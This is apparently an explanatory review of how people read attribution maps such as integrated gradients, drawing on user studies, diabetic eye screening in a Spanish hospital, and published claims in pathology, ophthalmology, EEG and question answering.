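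Dividing by the maximum makes weak maps look strong, but it also hides most of the attributions within each map. A few pixels usually have very large attributions, while most of the total is spread thinly over many others. In the integrated gradients map of a fireboat photograph, the 500 pixels with the largest attributions held only 7.7% of the total absolute attribution. A map of only those 500 pixels looked much like the full one, so viewers of the full map were missing most of the attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, a map would have to show around 150,000 pixels to cover 80% of the total.

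A screen typically has brightness levels from 0 to 255. To see 75% of the positive attributions in the fireboat map, a viewer would need to make out pixels with attributions 25 times smaller than the largest one. Those pixels get a brightness of about 10, which looks black. A reader may therefore decide that the hull played no part only because its pixels are too dark to see.

One remedy is clipping, which treats every attribution above some limit as equal to that limit. With the limit at the 99th percentile, the same faint pixels are a fifth of the maximum and get a brightness of about 50, which people can see. However, the top 1% of pixels then all look the same. Even without clipping, viewers cannot read the sizes of attributions accurately from a map, because people don't perceive brightness in proportion to pixel values.

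### Which drawings eye specialists preferred

Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to compare different drawings of the same attributions, which came from a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Each photograph went to two of the doctors, who first graded it themselves, then saw two maps side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment.

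The first comparison used 87 photographs. One map used plain scaling, and the other clipped attributions above the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th percentile to zero. The doctors preferred the plain maps by about two to one. They reported that the plain maps more often missed important features, while the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that they had probably clipped too much and suggested giving users a slider.

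The second comparison used 51 photographs and tested the clipped maps against outlines of the highlighted regions. The outlines leave the photograph visible. The doctors preferred them by about two to one, although they found that the outlines missed more features.

The study measured only the doctors' preferences, though the researchers say that their accuracy when using the maps would have been a better measure. The doctors could judge whether a highlighted spot was a sign of disease, but not whether the network relied on it. The clipped maps displayed more of the attributions, so some of the "irrelevant" spots may have affected the network's output.

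One of the clipped maps highlighted a notch in the photograph, which isn't a sign of diabetic eye disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that certain makes of camera may have taken more of the pictures of certain grades of disease, so the network could use the notch to predict the grade. They describe no intervention test of this explanation. If it is correct, the notch is a shortcut and the most useful thing on the map for anyone checking the network. But a doctor who prefers maps without irrelevant highlights would tend to choose the version that hides it.

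### Coloured words

Sundararajan and colleagues left text out of their analysis because a program can simply print one number per word. Many tools colour the words instead, which has its own problems.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to interpret coloured text in English and German. The colours directly showed how important each word was to the model, but the crowdworkers' judgements of importance also depended on features unrelated to the model, such as word length. Adjusting the colours to compensate for words that people over- or underrate reduced some of these distortions, as did using bar charts.

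In a 2023 follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues found that the colouring of neighbouring words changed how important people thought a word was. The effect depended on whether the neighbour was to the left or the right, and on whether the two words belonged together as a phrase. The researchers question whether programs should keep colouring words one at a time.

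Because the attributions from integrated gradients add up, a program can sum those of "New" and "York" and show a single value for the city. This hides the difference between the two words' attributions, which matters if one is positive and the other negative.

These experiments tested whether people understood what the colours were meant to show, which is separate from whether the colours were faithful to the model. A perfectly faithful attribution can still mislead a reader who misjudges the size of the number behind the colour.

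### Evidence from other attribution methods

Several experiments tested how well people use attribution maps but did not include integrated gradients. In one of them, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tried integrated gradients in a pilot study but dropped it because its maps were too noisy to be useful. The results below therefore mostly concern maps that are easier to read. They give some reason to doubt that integrated gradients would help people more in the same tasks, but they don't test it.

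Nguyen and colleagues showed 320 members of the public pictures with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was correct. A third of the pictures contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier. Some participants also saw a map from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence. Others saw a map from a program that marks whatever stands out in a picture, without using the classifier. Another group saw three similar photographs from the training data. The table gives the share of correct answers on pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, and on pictures of 120 dog breeds.

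| What participants saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation maps made people significantly worse than the confidence score alone, and so did the similar photographs.

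The results look better for maps if the altered pictures are left out and the rest are weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. The classifier alone, with the best cut-off on its confidence, then decided correctly on 80.8% of pictures. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with maps did better still, up to 88.8%. But the map made without the classifier gave a similar benefit. Since that map contained no information about how the classifier had reached its label, at least some of the improvement may come from drawing people's attention to the main object.

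In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to choose which of two networks was more likely to classify a picture correctly, and to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer. Some saw maps from SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Others saw an "oracle" map, which the researchers drew using hand-written rules to hint strongly at the right answer. None of the maps, including the oracle, significantly improved performance on either task.

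The study had 42 usable participants in seven groups, or about six people per group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. The groups' average accuracy on the first task ranged from 49% among people who saw SmoothGrad maps during both practice and the test to 80% among people who saw them only during practice.

The participants' descriptions of the networks are more revealing. In the blurring task, pictures that the network had labelled as having no bus or train kept that label after blurring. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this rule, but only 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps did. Some of the others proposed elaborate theories about viewing angles or streaks of colour. In the other task, though, 42% of the people who saw the oracle maps noticed that one network reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those without maps. Im and colleagues conclude that maps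 can change how people describe a network without improving their decisions about individual pictures.

People's feeling that they understand an attribution map is a poor guide to whether they do. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 graduates in information and communication technology with GradCAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. After an introduction and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then saw maps for three pictures from a category and predicted which of six other pictures the classifier would get right. Their predictions were wrong 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18 to 21 percentage points on average.

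The group shown GradCAM maps made the best predictions, but all three groups reported about the same trust and satisfaction, so asking users which maps they trust would not have revealed which maps helped them. Kares and colleagues had no group without maps, so their study cannot show whether any of the maps were better than none. GradCAM's advantage may come partly from its display, because only its maps were laid over a clearly visible photograph.

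Trust can also shift in the wrong direction. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated plain gradient maps from networks with ordinary training, networks trained to resist small deliberate distortions of the input, and networks with both that resistance training and an extra smoothing step. The students used a five-point scale to say whether, based on the map, they trusted the network's classification.

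| Network | Average trust | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Resistant to distortions | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Resistant, with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students trusted the most accurate network least. They called its maps too noisy and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object. But they were asked about the classification in front of them, and on ordinary pictures the cleaner maps came from the less accurate networks. Their ratings would make more sense if the pictures had been deliberately distorted to fool the network, since the ordinary network then got fewer than 10% right. The cleaner maps were also not clearly more faithful. On the clothing pictures, Bhusal and colleagues scored the maps by how much accuracy fell when they removed the highest-ranked pixels.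 The three networks scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, in the order of the table.

Professionals who use such tools at work make similar mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more. The participants used SHAP and a tool for generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature. They trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Technical training is evidently not enough to prevent people from misreading even charts of tabular data, which are much simpler than maps of pixels.

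### When explanations make people check

Other research suggests that the right kind of explanation can make people more careful. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as the share of an AI system's wrong answers that people accept. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Many earlier studies found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues think one reason is that checking the explanation in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task alone.

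They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

- Difficulty: the highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy rose as well.
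- Form of the explanation: when the route appeared as a list of written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than when it was highlighted. The written route was no better than having no explanation.
- Visibility of errors: in one version, the route turned blue after passing through a wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong answers.
- Reward: people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.

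The 15 participants are too few to show that over-reliance can fall to zero in general, and a maze task is unlike most real uses of AI. Still, the results are evidence that people don't inevitably defer to a machine. They also suggest that some of the disappointing findings about attribution maps could come from tasks where checking was hard or the reward was small.

### Do attribution maps make checking cheap?

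Looking at an attribution map seems to take little time, since it added only a few tenths of a second in Chu and colleagues' trial. But it can help people catch wrong predictions only if the maps for those predictions look different from the maps for right ones.

The maze experiments guaranteed such a difference, because only a route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is correct. Participants could therefore check the answer without solving the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues distinguish their highlighted routes, which show the steps to an answer, from methods such as SHAP, which show the features that contributed most.

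An attribution map does not prove that a prediction is correct. A network can respond mainly to the lines around someone's eyes and still be wrong about their age by 20 years. A map that highlights the eyes shows the viewer roughly where the evidence is, but the viewer must then judge the age unaided. In Adebayo and colleagues' pictures of birds and dogs, right and wrong labels led to very similar maps, so even a strong incentive would not have helped anyone find the wrong labels.

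The three similar photographs in Nguyen and colleagues' study are more like the maze routes, because people can compare the picture directly with examples of the suggested label. This may be why the photographs helped most with ImageNet pictures and didn't help with dog breeds, where most people don't know which differences between two similar dogs matter.

Attribution maps are more promising for tasks that are mainly searches, such as when a network reports a tiny lesion somewhere in a large scan or one unusual clause in a 200-page contract. If the map points to the right place, an expert can inspect it in seconds instead of searching the whole scan or contract. The expert checks the original evidence, so the map doesn't have to be a perfect account of what the network did. The trials in eye screening test how well this works with doctors.

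Attribution maps help less when the network reports that a scan is healthy, because there is no single place to inspect and a dark area on the map doesn't prove that the area is healthy. An expert who wants to catch a missed lesion still has to search the whole scan. The display also matters, since plain scaling can leave real lesions dark and heavy clipping can highlight extra places that waste the expert's time.

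Developers can also use maps to look for flaws in the network. If a map highlights the wall behind a face, the network may be relying on the wall, and a developer can test this by changing the wall and running the network again. Chu and colleagues' participants could not run such a test, so those who noticed the colours on the wall could not find out whether the wall mattered, and the predicted ages still seemed about right.

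## Diabetic eye screening, in a reader study and in a hospital

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Its signs include microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and pale deposits called exudates. Doctors look for these signs in photographs of the back of the eye and grade the disease as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The proliferative stage is the most likely to cause blindness. Much of the work is searching for small spots, so an attribution map could plausibly help.

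### Ophthalmologists with and without the heat map

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested this with ten ophthalmologists: five generalists, four retina specialists and a retina fellow. They read 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes, under three conditions:

- Unaided: the photograph alone.
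- Grades only: the photograph and a bar chart of the model's score for each grade.
- Grades plus heat map: the same, with an integrated gradients map.

Because it includes a grades-only condition, the study can separate the effect of the map from that of the prediction, which many studies of medical AI cannot do.

Seeing the model's grades alone made readers more accurate (P < 0.001), meaning that their grades more often exactly matched a reference grade experts had agreed on. Seeing the grades with a heat map made readers more accurate for patients with the disease (P < 0.001) but less accurate for patients without it (P = 0.006). In most cases, the grades and heat map together were only as effective as the grades alone.

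Screening programmes usually care most about moderate or worse disease. The last two columns below convert the averages into errors per 1,000 patients.

| Condition | Diagnostic sensitivity (95% interval) | Diagnostic specificity (95% interval) | Missed, per 1,000 with moderate or worse disease | False alarms, per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) | 206 | 34 |
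| Grades only | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) | 125 | 39 |
| Grades plus heat map | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) | 113 | 45 |

The intervals for false alarms are 26 to 41 for unaided readers, 33 to 45 with grades, and 39 to 52 with grades and a heat map. They overlap, and Sayres and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rose without a corresponding drop in specificity. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the rates are equal, especially since the same ten doctors worked under all three conditions.

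If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have moderate or worse disease, and the averages are accurate, showing the grades would prevent about eight missed cases and add four or five false alarms. Adding the heat map would prevent about one more missed case and add about five more false alarms.

Specificity also leaves out some of the errors on healthy eyes. Grading a healthy eye as mild lowers a doctor's accuracy, but it doesn't count as a false alarm for moderate disease. Accuracy on healthy eyes can therefore fall while specificity barely moves. Seventy percent of the images showed no retinopathy, according to the study's co-author Ehsan Rahimy, a consultant to Google, in Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019).

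The doctors did more than copy the model. With its help, general ophthalmologists only matched the model's accuracy, while retina specialists did better than either the model or unaided specialists, according to Medical Xpress (2019). Doctors with help were also more confident and took longer, though they did not know they were being timed. Grading sped up during the experiment in all three conditions, most sharply with the heat map.

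### Why healthy eyes might look diseased

Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, summarize the study as finding that, for healthy eyes, the heat maps could lead doctors to report disease that wasn't there, but that this effect weakened as the doctors learned to use the maps. This suggests that the doctors were partly misreading the maps and that practice helped.

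One possible explanation is that the program scaled each map to its own largest attribution, which would give even a healthy eye bright spots. A doctor looking for small lesions may take the spots as evidence of disease.

Another possibility is that readers lose track of which output the map explains. If the map explains the score for "no disease", a bright spot counts towards a healthy grade. In a paper on drawing attributions, Sundararajan and colleagues, including Sayres, recommend labelling each map with the class it explains, the model's score for that class and the signs of the attributions. They also warn that doctors may ignore a cluttered map, and that a map tuned to highlight what doctors already consider important could encourage confirmation bias.

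Other accounts of the study were more favourable to the maps. In a post on Google's research blog, *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, Sayres and Krause (2018) said that assistance with grades and heat maps had improved accuracy and confidence, but did not mention the loss of accuracy on healthy eyes. Both of their examples of doctors catching missed disease came from the grades-only condition. In one, two of three unaided doctors saw no disease in an eye that a panel had graded as moderate. The model's highest score was also for no disease, but its bar chart showed some weight on moderate, and all three doctors who saw the chart chose the correct grade. A 2020 review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, describes heat maps with predictions as more accurate than predictions alone, but in most cases they were not.

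### From attributions to circles

The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has used integrated gradients in routine screening since July 2020. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) built the hospital's system, NaIA-RD, and describe it in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*. A nurse photographs the patient's eyes, and one of four specially trained general practitioners (GPs) decides whether to refer the patient. An ophthalmologist then reviews the referred photographs and decides who needs an examination in person.

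GPs see NaIA-RD's proposal before they assess the photographs. The system proposes referral if it detects more than mild disease or if a photograph is too poor to judge. Only a proposal based on disease comes with marks on the image, which the software produces as follows:

1. It computes integrated gradients for the network that detects the disease, using Captum and 20 steps.
2. A clustering algorithm called OPTICS collects highlighted pixels that lie close together, with a maximum distance of 23 and at least four pixels to a cluster.
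3. The software calculates a centre and a radius for each cluster.
4. The hospital's information system draws the resulting circles on the photograph.

Circles leave the photograph visible, like the outlines that ophthalmologists preferred in Sundararajan and colleagues' comparison, but they do not show the sizes of the attributions. A cluster that contributed a great deal gets the same kind of circle as one that contributed little, and a large radius means only that the pixels are spread out. Pinto and colleagues do not state which baseline they used or how the software selects pixels for clustering, so it is unclear whether negative attributions can produce a circle. They say that the circles usually highlight signs such as haemorrhages, and give an example, but do not report how often this happens.

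The system's score needs careful reading too. The disease network proposes referral once its estimated probability, p, exceeds 10%. Pinto and colleagues thought that a referral with a stated probability of 10% would seem odd, so they rescaled the result. Above the threshold,

score = 0.5 × (1 + (p − 0.1) / 0.9).

A probability of 10% therefore becomes a score of 0.5, and 55% becomes 0.75. A doctor who reads the score as a probability will overestimate the chance of disease, regardless of what the circles show.

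### Agreement before and after

To see whether the system influenced the GPs, Pinto and colleagues compared their decisions with its proposals, running it on old photographs for the years before 2020. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more than chance. It rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023.

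The GPs apparently got better at choosing whom to refer. Between 2018–2019 and 2022–2023, the average share of screened patients whom ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%, while the referral rate fell by 13.3%. This is reassuring, because greater agreement would be harmful if the system were usually wrong.

However, the study had no control group, and Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that something other than NaIA-RD may have changed the GPs' behaviour. Photograph quality also changed. The system classed 12.2% of cases as ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. Kappa includes these cases, and when poor photographs became common in 2020 and 2021, the GPs looked for disease in many that the system had classed as ungradable. Better photographs could therefore have raised agreement by 2023 even if the GPs' trust in the system had not changed.

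It is also impossible to separate the effect of the circles from that of the proposal, because the hospital introduced them together. It also gained enhanced photographs, a worklist that GPs could sort by the system's score, and automatic reports for accepted proposals, which make agreeing less work than disagreeing. In Sayres and colleagues' study, the grades alone produced most of the gain in sensitivity. The proposals may likewise have produced most of the effect in Navarre, though GPs with circles could respond differently from ophthalmologists with heat maps.

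The GPs varied widely in how they responded to the same display:

| GP | Cases, 2020–2023 | Referral proposals accepted | Non-referral proposals accepted | Kappa | Patients called in for examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 0.307 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 0.664 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 0.812 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 0.322 | 6.1% |

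All four doctors screened random cases from the same population, so the gap between 3.8% and 13.3% probably reflects the doctors more than their patients. GP 1, who handled 46% of the cases, seems to have trusted the system too little, but this doctor's kappa was still higher after the system arrived, staying between 0.20 and 0.32, compared with 0.05 in 2019. Pinto and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from a lack of standard screening protocols and from different levels of trust in AI.

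If the GPs over-trusted the system, they more likely did so when it proposed no referral. They accepted 98% of these proposals, which never came with circles. Pinto and colleagues argue that the system could safely do the first stage of screening alone, partly because the GPs found no case of sight-threatening disease that it had missed. But the GPs are a weak check, because they could have missed the same cases. In a sample of 122 decisions from 2019, they had referred only 43% of the patients whom a majority of three ophthalmologists considered referable, compared with 94% for NaIA-RD.

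### The referrals that doctors overruled

Overall, the GPs rejected about half of the system's referral proposals. An ophthalmologist blindly graded 328 of the rejected cases from 2020 and 2021 and considered 306 (93%) referable.

The result is strong evidence that GPs overruled many correct proposals, but it does not mean that 93% of all overruled proposals were correct. Pinto and colleagues chose cases that the GP had graded as mild disease, because they wanted the most difficult and meaningful ones. The GP had already seen signs of disease in these cases, and the system may have been wrong more often about patients whom the GP considered healthy.

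A different reviewer might also have reached a somewhat different total. When Pinto and colleagues compared each of three ophthalmologists at the hospital with the other two, using the system's verdict to break ties, the share of referable eyes each caught ranged from 78% to 93%. The review also tested only the proposals and not the circles, and a referral can be correct even if every circle is in the wrong place.

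### Showing maps only for positive predictions

Pinto and colleagues cite Sayres and colleagues to justify restricting the circles to disease referrals. They say heat maps can make graders more confident and accurate but also slower, so systems should show the maps only for positive predictions.

Sayres and colleagues found that accuracy fell for patients without the disease. This is a better reason for the hospital's policy than the extra time, which shrank with practice. The policy is therefore more sensible than its stated justification suggests, although Sayres and colleagues did not test it.

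The policy also has a gap, because it depends on what the system predicts, whereas the loss of accuracy was in patients who were actually healthy. In a test on 474 eyes, NaIA-RD detected referable disease with a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 95.2%. If 100 of every 1,000 eyes have referable disease, the system will put circles on about 92 of them and on about 43 of the other 900. The policy withholds a potentially misleading map for 857 eyes without referable disease, but around a third of the eyes with circles don't have referable disease either. On those eyes, the circles make a wrong proposal look better supported. Some of the 43 will have mild disease, so a circle there may still mark a real lesion.

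A later study comes closer to testing such a display. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked six ophthalmologists, three of them co-authors, to say whether photographs showed any retinopathy. Boxes marked the regions with the most evidence for disease, including on healthy eyes that the model had wrongly classified as diseased. The researchers warned the readers about this beforehand. Instead of using integrated gradients, they generated the boxes with a network that scores small patches of the photograph separately and averages the scores, so each box corresponds to a definite part of the calculation.

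| What readers saw | Accuracy, healthy eyes | Accuracy, mild disease | Average time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | 56.7% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| Prediction and confidence | 84.2% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
| Prediction, confidence and boxes | 81.7% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Adding boxes to the prediction made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group. The small drop on healthy eyes fits what Sayres and colleagues found, but it could easily be chance. The boxes did make readers significantly faster, whereas heat maps slowed readers down in the earlier study. A few boxes may take less time to check than a map of scattered pixels. The photographs were also unusually difficult, since the researchers chose a set in which the model would be wrong on a quarter of the images.

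### Comparing heat maps with marked lesions

Hospitals would have more reason to rely on circles or heat maps if these reliably highlighted lesions. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tested ten methods, including integrated gradients, on three networks that grade retinopathy. They used 81 photographs on which retina specialists had marked four types of lesion pixel by pixel.

They divided each photograph into a grid of 10 by 10 squares and picked the 15 squares with the most marked lesions and the 15 with the highest values in the heat map. Their score is

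score = (squares in both sets) / (the smaller of 15 and the number of squares with lesions).

Microaneurysms are crucial for early diagnosis but made up only 1% of the marked pixels, so each of their pixels counted about 47 times as much as a haemorrhage pixel. A map of random values would score 0.15 on average, because it picks 15 squares out of 100.

The combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on the 54 photographs in the main comparison. All beat random maps, but even the best, GradCAM on the VGG16 network, missed about half of the most important squares. Integrated gradients did not come first on any of the three networks. The comparison somewhat favoured GradCAM, since the researchers tried it on every layer of each network and kept the layer that worked best, but reported no similar search for a good baseline for integrated gradients. Djoumessi and colleagues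 also found that boxes derived from integrated gradients were much less likely to contain a marked lesion than boxes from their own network.

A faithful map can still get a low score. The specialists left some signs of the disease unmarked, such as abnormal new vessels, and the network may have used those signs. It may also have relied on a shortcut, like the notch that Sundararajan and colleagues noticed, in which case a faithful map should score badly.

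A high score does not prove faithfulness either, because overlap with an expert's markings tests plausibility. A high score is also weak evidence that the grade is right. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading* (2025) counts how often integrated gradients highlighted marked lesions in 415 photographs of moderate disease. The highlights touched microaneurysms in 94% of the photographs that the network graded correctly and 81% of those it graded incorrectly. They also touched the optic disc, a normal part of every eye, in 98% of the correctly graded photographs and all of the incorrectly graded ones.

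## Published claims that rest on attributions

Researchers in many fields use attribution maps to support claims about what a model has learned. Some test these claims by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as expected from the map. Others rely on the map alone. An untested claim may still be true, but a map on its own usually fits several explanations.

### Lung tissue under the microscope

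*An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* (Sunitha and Vellingiri, 2026) describes a network trained to sort microscope images of stained lung tissue into benign tissue and two kinds of cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The network labelled 94% of 2,250 test images correctly.

They then drew maps with integrated gradients, which highlighted the edges of cell nuclei and dense spots inside them, and with Grad-CAM++, a variant of GradCAM, which highlighted areas crowded with tumour cells. Sunitha and Vellingiri conclude that the maps confirm the model's decisions are based on diagnostically relevant structures, which they call a prerequisite for clinical trust and regulatory approval. They report no test in which they altered those structures, and they do not state the baseline.

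A network that relied on something else could produce much the same maps. The stain colours nuclei blue-purple, so a network that responded only to the amount or shade of the stain would highlight nuclei too. The training images included random colour changes, which makes this less likely. Nuclei also have sharp outlines, which can stay visible in a map even during the randomisation check.

The network might also recognize individual images. The dataset's makers produced its 15,000 lung images by altering a much smaller set of originals, and Sunitha and Vellingiri acknowledge that copies of the same original may be in both the training and the test set. A network that memorized how the nuclei are arranged in each original would score well, and its attributions would highlight nuclei.

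The agreement between the two methods adds little evidence. Grad-CAM++ covers only one of the network's two branches, and an image of a tumour is so full of tumour cells that most maps would overlap with them. A highlight on tumour cells also doesn't show how the network tells the two cancers apart, which is the hardest part of the task. Of the network's 134 errors, 133 confused one cancer with the other.

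An intervention could separate these explanations. If the network relies on the shape of nuclei, distorting them should change its output, while changing only the colour of the stain should barely change it. Testing the network on images from another laboratory would show whether it had memorized the originals, and the paper lists such an evaluation as future work.

Elsewhere in the paper, Sunitha and Vellingiri had expected the network's uncertainty estimate to be higher when its prediction was wrong. When they tested this, the estimate averaged 0.0261 for wrong predictions and 0.0269 for right ones, so they withdrew the claim.

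### A trust score for eye photographs

Parra and colleagues devised a trust score for ocular toxoplasmosis that quantifies a similar inference. The score is the share of correctly diagnosed photographs of diseased eyes in which attributions are significantly higher on the lesions.

| Network | Accuracy | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with six layers | 75% | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | 94% | 0.14 |
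| VGG16 | 97% | 0.21 |

Parra and colleagues infer that experienced doctors may find the predictions of the most accurate networks harder to trust. The test set had only 32 photographs, half of them showing disease, so the scores are based on about eight trusted predictions for the small network and two or three for each of the others.

A network can get a high score without recognizing lesions. Suppose a network's output is the average brightness of the photograph. With a black baseline, each pixel's attribution is proportional to its brightness. Active lesions are white or yellow, so they get higher attributions than most of the retina, and the prediction counts as trustworthy. But this network would also give a high output for an overexposed photograph of a healthy eye.

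A low score doesn't show that a network ignores the lesions either. Parra and colleagues keep the signs when they add up a pixel's three attributions. So a network whose diagnosis depended entirely on a large lesion could still fail the test if the lesion's interior had negative attributions, as in the retinal example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Deeper networks also tend to produce more scattered maps, which could lower the scores of ResNet18 and VGG16.

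Researchers could test whether the networks rely on the lesions by painting over the lesions with healthy-looking retina and comparing the effect with that of painting over an equal area elsewhere. Whether doctors trust some networks more than others is a separate question, and Parra and colleagues leave a study with ophthalmologists to future work. Their prediction about trust could well be right, since the students in Bhusal and colleagues' experiment also trusted the most accurate network least. But that would show how people react to maps, and a hospital that chose its network by this score would have picked the one that missed a quarter of the diseased eyes.

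### Depression and brain recordings

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, partly tested their attributions. They trained a network to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When tested on people it had not seen in training, the network classified 91% correctly. The researchers then ranked the 19 electrodes by average attribution, and several on the right side of the head came near the top.

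They repeated the ranking with a second baseline and report that it stayed reasonably stable, but they give no figures for this in the text. It is also unclear which baselines they compared. In the methods section, the baselines are a flat signal of zero and random noise that matches the training data, but in the results they are a flat signal and a baseline specific to each participant.

A comparison with permutation is more informative, because permutation is an intervention. It shuffles one electrode's signals among the recordings and measures how much the network's output changes. Šarčević and Frid compared the resulting ranking with the one from integrated gradients using Kendall's τ:

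τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Nineteen electrodes form 171 pairs, and the τ of 0.89 means that the two methods ordered about 162 of those pairs the same way. This is good evidence that integrated gradients, averaged over many recordings, ranked the electrodes by how much the network relied on them.

Integrated gradients agreed even more closely with GradCAM (0.93), but this is weaker evidence. GradCAM cannot distinguish individual electrodes well, so the researchers supplemented it with gradient times input, a close relative of integrated gradients. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, had a τ of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, so it ordered around 50 of the 171 pairs differently.

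The agreement also covers only averages, so a doctor looking at the map of a single recording could not assume it was as reliable. When Šarčević and Frid looked at which moments of a recording had high attributions, the results were unstable, so they concentrated on the electrodes.

Neither comparison tests whether the highlighted electrodes reveal anything about depression. The healthy participants took no psychiatric medication, and the paper does not state whether the patients did. The men with depression were also older, with an average age of 45 compared with 36 for the healthy men. Medication and age both affect EEG signals. If the network had learned to detect either, changing the baseline or the attribution method would not reveal it, but testing the network on unmedicated patients and on healthy people of the same age might.

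Šarčević and Frid call their work exploratory and do not claim to have found a marker of depression. They note that the emphasis on frontal, temporal and posterior regions broadly fits earlier research, but this is a weak check because those regions contain 16 of the 19 electrodes in the standard layout. The emphasis on the right side is more specific.

### Changing the words of a question

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used attributions to form hypotheses about three question-answering models, then tested those hypotheses by editing the inputs.

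One model answered questions about photographs. When someone asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were, it correctly answered "very". But few words in the question had high attributions, and "symmetrical" was not one of them. When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very".

The researchers used the same photograph with an empty question as the baseline, so the attributions measured only the effect of adding the question. They left out questions for which the model gave the same answer when the question was empty. In the remaining questions, generic words such as "what", "many" and "how" often had the highest attributions, while nouns often had very low ones. The researchers therefore suspected that the model relied too much on generic words and too little on what the question was about.

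To test the first half of this hypothesis, they added phrases that did not change the meaning of each question. Some phrases contained generic words with high attributions, while the control phrases contained words with low attributions.

| Phrase added before the question | Attributions of its words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High | 32.5% |
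| "what is the answer to" | High | 31.7% |
| "tell me" | Low | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | Low | 55.7% |
| "answer this for me" | Low | 49.8% |

The controls make this a good test because they show that any extra words cause some errors, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the generic words. The control phrases are shorter on average, which could explain part of the difference, but "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and still differ by 17 percentage points. If a question counts as correct only when the model answers it correctly with all three phrases in a group, accuracy falls to 19% with the generic words and 46.9% with the controls.

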